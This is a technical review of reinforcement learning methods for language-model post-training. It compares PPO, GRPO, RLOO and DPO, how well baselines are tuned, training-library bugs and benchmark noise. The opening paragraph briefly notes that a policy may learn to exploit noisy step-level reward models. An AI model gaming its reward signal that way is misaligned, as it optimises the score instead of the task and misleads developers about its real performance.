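GRPO can do most of this too. Lambert explains that it normalizes step rewards and gives each step the sum of the rewards that follow. Step rewards have also been less useful than one might expect. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that rewarding only the outcome can work better in reinforcement learning, because models that score individual steps are noisy and the policy may learn to exploit them.

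PPO's clearest remaining advantage is that it can learn from one response per prompt. This is why SAO, the method behind GLM-5.2, brought back the value model for long agent tasks. Hou and colleagues also think single responses suit learning in an environment that changes during training.

*Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) warns that methods based on probability ratios, including both PPO and GRPO, don't transfer easily to recommendation systems, where the tokens identify items and the rewards come from imperfect teacher models.

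### What the other methods leave out

The table shows the standard form of each method.

| Method | Value model | Clipping | Fresh samples | Source of reward | Responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reward model or automatic check | One or more |
| GRPO | No | Yes | Yes | Reward model or automatic check | A group, often 8 to 32 |
| RLOO | No | No | Yes | Reward model or automatic check | At least two |
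| REINFORCE | No | No | Yes | Reward model or automatic check | One or more |
| DPO | No | No | No | Stored preferences, no reward model | A stored pair |

All of these methods except DPO make a token more or less likely in proportion to an advantage. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) shows that many recent algorithms have a similar gradient. Researchers can therefore take parts from one method and use them in another. For example, RLOO normally has no clipping, but Çağatan and colleagues added it for their RLHF experiments.

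This makes PPO useful as a baseline. If GRPO matches PPO on a task, the value model probably didn't help enough there to justify its extra compute and memory. If RLOO matches GRPO, clipping probably wasn't needed. These conclusions hold only if the two methods are otherwise identical, which is less common than the table suggests.

### How GRPO calculates advantages

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. The policy generates $G$ responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is

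$$A_i = \frac{R_i - m}{s}$$

where $R_i$ is the response's reward, and $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. Suppose the policy answers a math problem four times, and only the first answer is right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The table compares GRPO's advantages with those of RLOO and Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

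| Response | Reward | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1.73 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Each of the others | 0 | −0.58 | −0.25 | −0.33 |

RLOO compares each response with the average of the other three. Lambert shows that its advantages are always $G/(G-1)$ times those of Dr. GRPO, where $G$ is the number of responses per prompt, so the two differ only by a constant factor when $G$ is the same for every prompt.

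Dividing by the standard deviation makes a bigger difference, because it changes how much each question counts. If a fraction $p$ of the responses are right, the absolute advantages add up to $2G\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with the division and $2Gp(1-p)$ without it. A question with one right answer in 16 counts 48% as much as a question with eight under GRPO, but only 23% as much under Dr. GRPO. The Dr. GRPO paper treats the extra weight as a bias. Lambert points out that it may be valuable, since a rare success on a hard question can teach the policy a lot.

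### Is GRPO just PPO without a value model?

GRPO also differs from PPO in where it applies the KL penalty. Standard GRPO adds it to the loss, so the penalty doesn't change the advantages as it does in PPO, which subtracts it from the reward.

Implementations also differ in how they average the loss. Standard GRPO averages first over the tokens in each response, then over the responses. Suppose two wrong answers have the same advantage, but one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. Each token in the short answer gets ten times the weight of a token in the long one, so the policy learns less from each token of a long wrong answer. Lambert warns that such biases can lead a model to overthink. DAPO gives every token in the batch equal weight, and PPO implementations differ in which average they use.

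If a comparison between PPO and GRPO uses the default settings of two different programs, the result may reflect differences in the averaging rule or the KL penalty as well as the value model. GRPO also covers fewer prompts for the same number of responses. A controlled comparison would keep the KL penalty, averaging rule and number of responses the same and change only the method of estimating advantages.

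### How DPO avoids reinforcement learning

DPO starts from the formula for the ideal RLHF policy given by Ziegler and colleagues, in which the reference model's probabilities are multiplied by $e^{S(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving that formula for the score gives

$$S(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the ideal policy's probabilities add up to 1. It depends only on the prompt. The reward model's loss uses the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so this constant cancels. Replacing the ideal policy with the one being trained gives DPO's loss:

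$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h(y_w) - \beta\, h(y_l)\big)$$

Here $h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the amount by which training has changed the log-probability of response $y$. As before, $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. In effect, the language model becomes its own reward model, and training needs only stored pairs of responses.

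At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so the difference in brackets is zero and the loss is 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta = 0.1$, the difference becomes 0.139 and the loss falls to 0.626.

However, the loss depends only on how the two responses change relative to each other. If the preferred response becomes half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the loss is even lower, at 0.616. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be bad ones that no human compared. PPO would eventually sample and score such responses, but DPO uses a fixed, pre-collected dataset (*Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, 2026).

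In theory, DPO and RLHF have the same ideal policy, but a comparison between DPO and PPO changes the value model, clipping, sampling and reward model at once. The comparison can show which method works better in a given setting, but not which of these differences explains the result.

### The two meanings of "PPO"

In 2026, Qi and colleagues called PPO the de facto standard for reinforcement learning on language models. The same year, *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* called GRPO a de facto standard for teaching them to reason. The two statements are compatible because Qi and colleagues define PPO by its clipped loss, regardless of how the advantages are estimated, which makes GRPO a form of PPO.

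Other researchers use "PPO" only for the full method with a value model. In Lambert's comparison of algorithms, PPO estimates advantages with a learned value function, and the causal reasoning study calls that function the key distinction between PPO and GRPO.

Whether PPO is still dominant can depend on how it is defined. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists nine sets of public models trained on math with verifiable rewards. Six used GRPO, two used PPO and one used RLOO. At least eight of the nine used PPO if the term includes GRPO, but only two used the full method. The list is not a representative sample, because the researchers chose these models for their experiments and one project appears twice. There seems to be no systematic count of the baselines used across papers.

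Some methods don't fit either definition well. Open-Reasoner-Zero and SAO both have a value model, but clipping never took effect in Open-Reasoner-Zero's training, and SAO replaces PPO's clipping with a different rule.

In Qi and colleagues' main experiments, DPPO beat methods that don't use a value model. This is evidence against PPO's clipping rule, but it doesn't show that DPPO would beat a well-tuned PPO with a value model.

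### Which baselines do researchers use now?

GRPO is the usual baseline for reasoning and agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the dominant baseline for agents, and the survey of graphical interfaces calls it the dominant algorithm in that field. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) compares GRPO with REINFORCE++, a modified version of REINFORCE, as the two mainstream algorithms. *SEARL* (2026), which trains agents to build and reuse tools, includes GRPO, DAPO and REINFORCE++ among its baselines.

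GRPO has also replaced PPO as the complete method from which researchers remove parts. The study of complicated loss functions tests whether REINFORCE with GRPO's group-relative advantages can match GRPO.

Some researchers still use PPO for reasoning. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) trains the same model on the same data with each of the three methods. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) uses standard PPO to study how conversational habits emerge during training, after finding that GRPO earned almost the same reward in a small test.

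PPO has kept more of its position as the default in preference training. Wolfe writes that developers usually use PPO for RLHF and GRPO for verifiable rewards. Srivastava and Aggarwal describe the typical sequence as supervised training, a reward model and then an algorithm such as PPO. But *WildTrace* (October 2026) describes modern training as supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, and gives GRPO as its example of reinforcement learning. Recent RLHF experiments also don't always include full PPO. Qi and colleagues compared DPPO with GRPO, and Çağatan and colleagues compared CFPO with clipped RLOO.

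The case for using PPO as a baseline is strongest in research on value models, because the comparison can isolate a change to the value model. These studies also need to show that a value model is worth having. *Li²SAO* (2026), which builds on SAO, therefore reports the performance gap between its simpler version and GRPO.

Papers sometimes misdescribe the methods used as baselines. AgentGym-RL attributes GRPO's stability to a "learned baseline", but GRPO uses an average instead of learning one. SEARL says GRPO is theoretically guaranteed to improve steadily, but even PPO has no such guarantee. *APPO* (2026) describes CISPO as limiting the weight of a whole response, while Lambert's formula for CISPO limits the weight of each token. Readers who want to know what a new method has beaten should check the baseline's loss function and settings rather than rely on its name.

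### What do developers report using?

Technical reports show which algorithms developers use for their own models, and several large open-weight models used GRPO or something close to it.

| Model | Reported reinforcement learning method | Value model |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | CISPO | No |
| GLM-5 | GRPO for reasoning, a related group method for agents | No |
| GLM-5.2 | SAO | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4 | GRPO for specialist models | No |

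For reasoning tasks, *GLM-5* (2026) reports sampling 32 responses per prompt and clipping the probability ratio to between 0.8 and 1.28. It also reports excluding any token whose probability in the training program was less than half or more than twice its probability in the sampling program. The report describes this training as entirely on-policy. If that means one update per batch, clipping had no effect and the token filter was the only active limit.

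For agent tasks, GLM-5's developers subtracted the group's average reward but did not divide by the standard deviation. They also ignored every token whose probability ratio fell outside fixed limits, whether its advantage was positive or negative. PPO would keep such a token if its update moved its probability back towards the old value, so GLM-5's agent training is not quite PPO even in the broad sense.

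*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a larger change. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in areas such as math and coding, using supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO. It then combined more than ten of them into one model through on-policy distillation, which replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage used for DeepSeek-V3.2. In this method, the new model writes its own responses and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities, minimizing

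$$\sum_i w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is a specialist and $w_i$ is its weight.

Developers can do this with existing reinforcement learning software by using the teacher's log-probability minus the new model's as the advantage. If the teacher gives a sampled token a probability of 0.6 and the new model gives it 0.3, the advantage is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and training makes the token more likely. GLM-5's final stage works this way and uses only one response per prompt, because the teacher replaces the group average.

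DeepSeek found that judging each position by its sampled token made the gradient noisy and often destabilized training, so it compares the probabilities of all the tokens in the vocabulary, more than 100,000 of them. To save memory, it stores the teachers' final internal states and recalculates the probabilities when needed. Qi and colleagues make a similar criticism of PPO's clipping, which also judges each position by its sampled token.

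DeepSeek has also stopped using conventional reward models that output a single score. For tasks without an automatic check, the policy itself evaluates responses against written criteria, and reinforcement learning trains it to both answer and evaluate. GLM-5's developers still use conventional reward models for general tasks, alongside fixed rules and language models that write evaluations.

These reports cover only open-weight models, and so does Wolfe's claim that GRPO is the most common choice. OpenAI and Anthropic described their PPO training in detail in 2022, but the leading closed labs publish little about the algorithms behind their current models, so outsiders can't tell whether PPO with a value model is still the default for the strongest systems.

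## Do the methods said to beat PPO beat a well-tuned PPO?

DPO, the best-tested alternative, generally does not beat a well-tuned PPO. It beat PPO in the experiments in its original paper, but PPO did better in two later studies, by a wide margin on programming problems and by less than a point on a broad set of benchmarks. There is less evidence on GRPO and newer methods, because few comparisons include a carefully tuned PPO with a value model.

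### The original DPO experiments

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, compared DPO with PPO on three tasks.

| Task | Model | PPO baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 large | Two versions, one with extra tuning | DPO earned more reward at every KL divergence |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | Started from the same supervised model as DPO | Win rate over human-written summaries: DPO 61%, PPO 57% |
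| Dialogue | Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | A model downloaded from the internet | PPO did no better than the untuned Pythia model |

In the film-review task, an existing sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and some PPO runs trained on it directly. DPO trained only on pairs of reviews that the classifier had ranked, yet it achieved higher reward than those runs at the same KL divergence from the reference model.

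We can learn more from this result about the PPO runs than about the limits of PPO. At a given KL divergence, no policy can earn more than the ideal policy in Ziegler and colleagues' formula, which both methods try to reach. If DPO earned more than PPO with the true reward, PPO must have stopped short of the ideal. Rafailov and colleagues tried to improve PPO by normalizing the rewards, tuning other settings, using batches of 1,024 and trying four KL targets, but their experiment can't show whether better settings would have closed the gap.

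GPT-4 judged the summaries. Both win rates in the table come from sampling at temperature 0, and PPO's fell sharply at higher temperatures. In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when its instructions asked for a concise summary and 47% of the time when they didn't, so the wording of the instructions changed which method won.

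The dialogue experiment compared DPO with a rough substitute for PPO. Rafailov and colleagues could not find a prompt or sampling temperature at which the downloaded PPO model beat the untuned one, so they sampled 128 responses from a supervised model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well as this substitute or better.

The experiments may also understate DPO's performance, since DPO had almost no tuning. They show that DPO was much easier to get working, which helps explain its popularity, but not that it beats a well-tuned PPO.

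### Tuning reverses the result on code

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, started from a puzzle. DPO led many academic benchmarks, while the most successful commercial chatbots used PPO. They suspected that academic PPO runs were poorly tuned, and made three changes:

- They normalized the advantages.
- They used a much larger batch than the original 64 responses. Their default was 512.
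- They let the reference model slowly follow the policy, by making its weights a moving average of the policy's.

The table shows the effect on APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty, for Code Llama with 34 billion parameters. A problem counts as solved if at least one of the model's five programs passes the tests. This version of DPO trained on the model's own programs, labelled right or wrong based on the tests.

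| Method | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| DPO on the model's own programs | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| PPO, batch of 64 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + normalized advantages | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + large batch | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + moving reference model | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

PPO beat DPO by about 10 points on the introductory problems, but only after tuning. In the first run, PPO scored 18.0% against DPO's 34.2%. PPO's advantage also depended on model size. With 7 billion parameters, PPO beat DPO but scored slightly below supervised training alone (29.4% against 30.0%).

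Tuning mattered much less for dialogue. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, PPO scored 0.706 on a separate reward model before tuning and 0.718 after it. PPO was ahead of DPO, which scored 0.611, even before tuning. The GPT-4 evaluation was less decisive. It favored PPO's response on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's on 30, with 28 ties. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

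Xu and colleagues also give an extreme example of DPO shifting probability to responses nobody compared, a weakness described earlier. Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never produces C, and the only training pair prefers A to B. DPO's loss reaches its minimum whenever B's probability is zero, even if the model now produces C 90% of the time. PPO's KL penalty rules this out, because the penalty becomes infinite if the model produces a response that the reference model never does. Real models don't give any response a probability of exactly zero, and training may not find such a bad solution, so the example shows a possible failure rather than a typical one.

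Their safety experiments suggest that the underlying problem is real. DPO suffered when the stored responses were unlike the model's own.

| Training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model | Safe responses |
|---|---|
| DPO | 55.4% |
| DPO after supervised training on safe responses from the dataset | 71.8% |
| DPO on the model's own responses, fourth round | 99.9% |
| PPO | 99.5% |

The last DPO version matched PPO on safety, but an evaluation model rated its responses as much less helpful.

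This study has the opposite weakness to the original one, because here DPO was tuned less than PPO. Xu and colleagues tried several batch sizes and values of $\beta$ for DPO but list only one learning rate. On CodeContest, a harder set of programming problems, ordinary DPO solved no problems and produced meaningless code, while supervised training alone solved 15.2% and PPO 22.4%. A run that destroys the model's abilities is weak evidence of how well the method can work. The moving reference model also lets PPO drift further from the original model than a fixed one would, and the main results don't include the KL divergence.

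### Data, reward model or algorithm?

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much the algorithm matters compared with the rest of the training setup. They started from Tülu 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model, and used the same preference pairs for both methods. DPO trained on the pairs directly, while PPO used a reward model trained on them. They averaged scores over six categories covering 11 benchmarks, and the model scored 56.8 before preference training.

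| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points. But the choice of dataset made a much bigger difference. DPO's score varied by 6.3 points across the five, and DPO trained on the best one easily beat PPO trained on any of the others.

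The difference between PPO and DPO also varied widely by skill. PPO was 2.9 points better at coding and 2.3 points better on safety, but 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. The safety advantage comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, where the safety score fell from 91.8 before training to 79.4 with PPO and 67.3 with DPO. On the other four datasets, PPO's safety score was 0.2 points lower than DPO's on average.

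Ivison and colleagues found that a better reward model improved PPO only slightly on average. They replaced the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one. When they used each reward model to pick the best of 16 responses, the improvement over the supervised model rose from 5.8 to 10.3 points. PPO's average score rose from 62.2 to 62.8, although its score on GSM8K rose from 53% to 58%.

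Unlike DPO, PPO can train on new prompts without new preference pairs, because the reward model scores whatever the policy writes. With prompts from GSM8K's training set and a large reward model, PPO raised the GSM8K score from 46% to 62%.

The main result also held for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, where DPO scored 64.1 and PPO scored 64.9 with a small reward model and 65.8 with a large one. (Ivison and colleagues write in one place that DPO did better in these runs, but their own table shows the opposite.)

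DPO and PPO had the same amount of labelled data, but PPO used more compute. A developer with a fixed budget might gain more from better preference data than from switching from DPO to PPO.

Together, the two 2024 studies suggest that PPO's advantage is largest when an automatic check provides a reliable reward, as in programming, and small for general assistants.

### Newer comparisons

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, from December 2025, is one of the few recent studies to train full PPO alongside its successors on the same data. The study trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and then tested it on four general benchmarks.

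| Benchmark | Before training | PPO | GRPO | DAPO without dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.4% | 50.3% | 50.8% | 53.3% |
| MATH | 23.3% | 25.1% | 24.7% | 25.4% |
| BBH | 35.3% | 36.8% | 36.9% | 36.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.8% | 27.1% | 28.2% | 30.0% |

PPO and GRPO were practically tied on three of the four benchmarks. DAPO did best on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, but without dynamic sampling, a standard component that replaces groups of responses that are all right or all wrong. The study removed it after finding that it lowered accuracy and made each step over 25% slower. PPO also had a KL penalty, which standard DAPO leaves out.

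The paper gives one score per method, with no error ranges. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points from the choice of problems alone. The half-point gap between PPO and GRPO is much smaller than that. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so DAPO's 2.9-point lead there is too large to come from the choice of questions, but a second training run might still have changed it.

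Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, ran a much larger experiment, with about 240 training runs on Qwen models of four sizes. Li's software includes PPO, but the main comparison of eight algorithms leaves it out. The only reinforcement learning methods compared were three versions of GRPO, which Li ran only on the two smallest models. The study therefore can't show whether anything beats PPO, but its results are a reason to be cautious about such comparisons.

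The table shows GSM8K accuracy for four of the methods. SimPO is a variant of DPO that has no reference model and adjusts for response length.

| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 34.0% | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 85.8% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | Not run |

SimPO was the worst of these methods on the small models and the best on the largest. Much of this change comes from formatting, though Li attributes it to model scale. The main score counts an answer only if it appears in a fixed format. A more flexible way of finding the answer raises the 7-billion-parameter supervised model's score by 3.9 points to 80.3% and lowers SimPO's by 4.9 points to 80.9%, which makes them almost equal.

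The differences also nearly disappeared on other tests. Five methods trained on problems from GSM8K were 19.3 points apart on that benchmark but 0.5 points apart on the harder MATH benchmark.

Li also compared DPO with 19 variants on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, using five seeds each, and found none significantly better. But the experiment could have missed real improvements of several points. Even the best variant's 4.1-point lead was not significant, because results varied a lot between seeds and the significance threshold was adjusted for 19 comparisons.

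One of the GRPO versions used CISPO's loss and scored 0.15% on the smallest model, with more than 70% of tokens clipped. MiniMax trained a large commercial model with CISPO, so the low score is probably due to the settings or the code rather than the method.

For long reasoning, the most relevant evidence comes from the studies of value models described earlier. In ByteDance's experiments, plain PPO did far worse than GRPO and DAPO, but versions with better value training beat both. Whether GRPO and DAPO beat a well-tuned PPO therefore depends on which version counts as well tuned. The researchers had developed the improved versions themselves, so they had more reason to tune PPO well than to tune its rivals.

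Few of these comparisons hold compute equal. The BPCO experiments matched the number of responses but not the compute used by the value model, and the VinePPO study compared training time but tested only fairly short solutions.

### How a baseline ends up weak

Researchers usually spend more time on their own method than on the baseline. This can put their method ahead by luck alone, even if they report their results honestly. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the scores of each vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. If researchers run the baseline once and report the best of eight runs of their own method, their method will lead by about 2.8 points on average. Rerunning the chosen settings and scoring the new runs on new questions would remove this advantage.

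The results on APPS show that genuine tuning adds to the problem. The same caution applies to Ahmadian and colleagues' finding that simpler policy-gradient training beats PPO.

A different reward model can also worsen a PPO baseline's results. If one paper's PPO uses a small reward model and another's uses a large one, the difference in their results may be due to the reward models rather than PPO. The downloaded dialogue model in the DPO experiments is an extreme case, because someone else chose everything about its training.

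Differences in KL divergence cause a similar problem, because the policy that has moved further from its starting model may already be over-optimized. Ivison and colleagues found that longer PPO training kept raising scores on AlpacaEval but lowered them on GSM8K and on following exact instructions. The choice of stopping point or benchmark can therefore determine which method scores higher.

### When the software is at fault

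Software faults are harder to notice than poor settings. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found two faults that had weakened a baseline other than PPO in several published papers. That baseline was the usual sequence of supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, and the papers claimed to beat it with methods that mix the two.

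The more serious fault was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. When a batch is too large for the GPU's memory, the software splits it into smaller portions, adds up their gradients and then updates the weights. When the optimizer's data was kept in the computer's main memory instead of on the GPU, only the first portion's gradient reached the optimizer. With eight portions, seven-eighths of every batch had no effect on the weights. The program gave no error message, and the model still learned.

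The other fault was in how the training library OpenRLHF averaged the loss. Suppose one portion has 100 tokens with an average loss of 1, and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 2. The average over all tokens is 1.9. The faulty code would average the two averages and get 1.5, so each token in the small portion would count nine times as much as one in the large portion.

The table shows the effect on supervised training of a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over six benchmarks and three seeds.

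| Software | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both faults | 48.3 |
| Loss average corrected | 49.1 |
| Optimizer corrected | 53.4 |
| Both corrected | 54.0 |
| verl, a separate library | 53.8 |

The new methods ran on verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the optimizer fault affected only the baseline. After the corrections, supervised training followed by GRPO averaged 57.0 on six math benchmarks, while the best published score for a mixed method was 53.2. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores were 43.7 and 21.5. When Limozin and colleagues cut reinforcement learning from 500 steps to 50, the standard sequence still beat the mixed methods on the math benchmarks and used less compute.

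Poor settings hurt the baselines as much as the faults did. One of the papers used a learning rate ten times lower and a batch twice as large for its supervised baseline. Correcting these settings raised the baseline's score by 5.5 points and reduced the new method's lead from 7.6 points to 2.1.

The DeepSpeed fault dates from September 2024, so it can't explain the earlier results on DPO and PPO. It could have affected later PPO runs with the same memory settings, but Limozin and colleagues did not test PPO.

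Faults can also hide how uncertain a result is. In Li's experiments, the software did not pass the random seed to the code that orders the training data, so most supposedly independent runs were exact copies with identical scores. After the fix, two DPO runs on the 3-billion-parameter model scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

### How noisy is a benchmark score?

Many papers on reasoning report results on AIME, which has only 30 questions a year. One more right answer raises the score by 3.3 points. If a model answers about half of the questions correctly, the standard error is

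$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.091$$

or about 9 points. A model that scores 50% could easily score 40% or 60% on another set of 30 questions of the same kind.

Researchers often reduce this noise by sampling many answers to each question, but that removes only part of it. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each question in half of the test and a 10% chance of solving each of the rest. Sampling 32 answers per question instead of one only reduces the standard error from 9.1 points to 7.4, because most of the uncertainty comes from which questions are on the test.

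A comparison between two models is more precise if both answer the same questions, since a hard question lowers both scores. But researchers need several training runs to measure how much the results vary from one run to the next, because repeated sampling doesn't measure this.

Test settings also affect scores. In the December 2025 study, one existing model scored 52.2% on MATH500 when its answers were limited to 2,500 tokens and 73.4% when the limit was 16,000. This gap is many times larger than any between PPO, GRPO and DAPO in the same study, so scores from papers with different limits are not comparable. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) is a critique about such pitfalls and how to make results reproducible.

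### What would a fair comparison with PPO require?

| Part of the comparison | Keep equal | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Supervised model and training prompts | How the supervised model was made |
| Reward | Reward model or automatic check | Its accuracy, and its size if it is a model |
| Tuning | Number of trial runs for each method | Settings tried and how the final ones were chosen |
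| Compute | Total GPU time | Number of responses, and the cost of every extra model |
| Distance from the reference model | KL divergence at which the models are compared | Reward and quality at several KL divergences |
| Repetition | Number of training seeds | Every run, including those that collapsed |
| Evaluation | Questions, prompt format, length limit and temperature | Uncertainty from both the questions and the training runs |

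Researchers can't hold all of this equal in a single run. PPO uses more compute than DPO on the same preference pairs, so researchers who gave DPO the same compute could train a larger model or try more settings. Comparing PPO with GRPO raises a similar problem, because PPO's value model makes it use more compute for the same number of responses. The best solution is to plot quality against compute for each method, so that developers can see which works best at their own compute budget.

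A paper also needs to specify its PPO baseline, including at least the batch size, both learning rates, the number of updates per batch, $\lambda$ for the policy and for the value model, the value model's starting weights, and the KL coefficient. Researchers already know that PPO with $\lambda = 0.95$ and no value pretraining can collapse on long responses, so beating that baseline is weak evidence that a method beats well-tuned PPO.

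The clearest test of a claim about one component, such as a new clipping rule, is to change only that component in a working PPO implementation. Cai and colleagues did this when they put their clipping rule into PPO with a value model.

Finally, researchers should check that their baseline works before they try to beat it. They can reproduce a published PPO result or run the same settings in a second library. Such a check helped Limozin and colleagues find the faults in OpenRLHF and DeepSpeed, because verl scored better with the same data and model.
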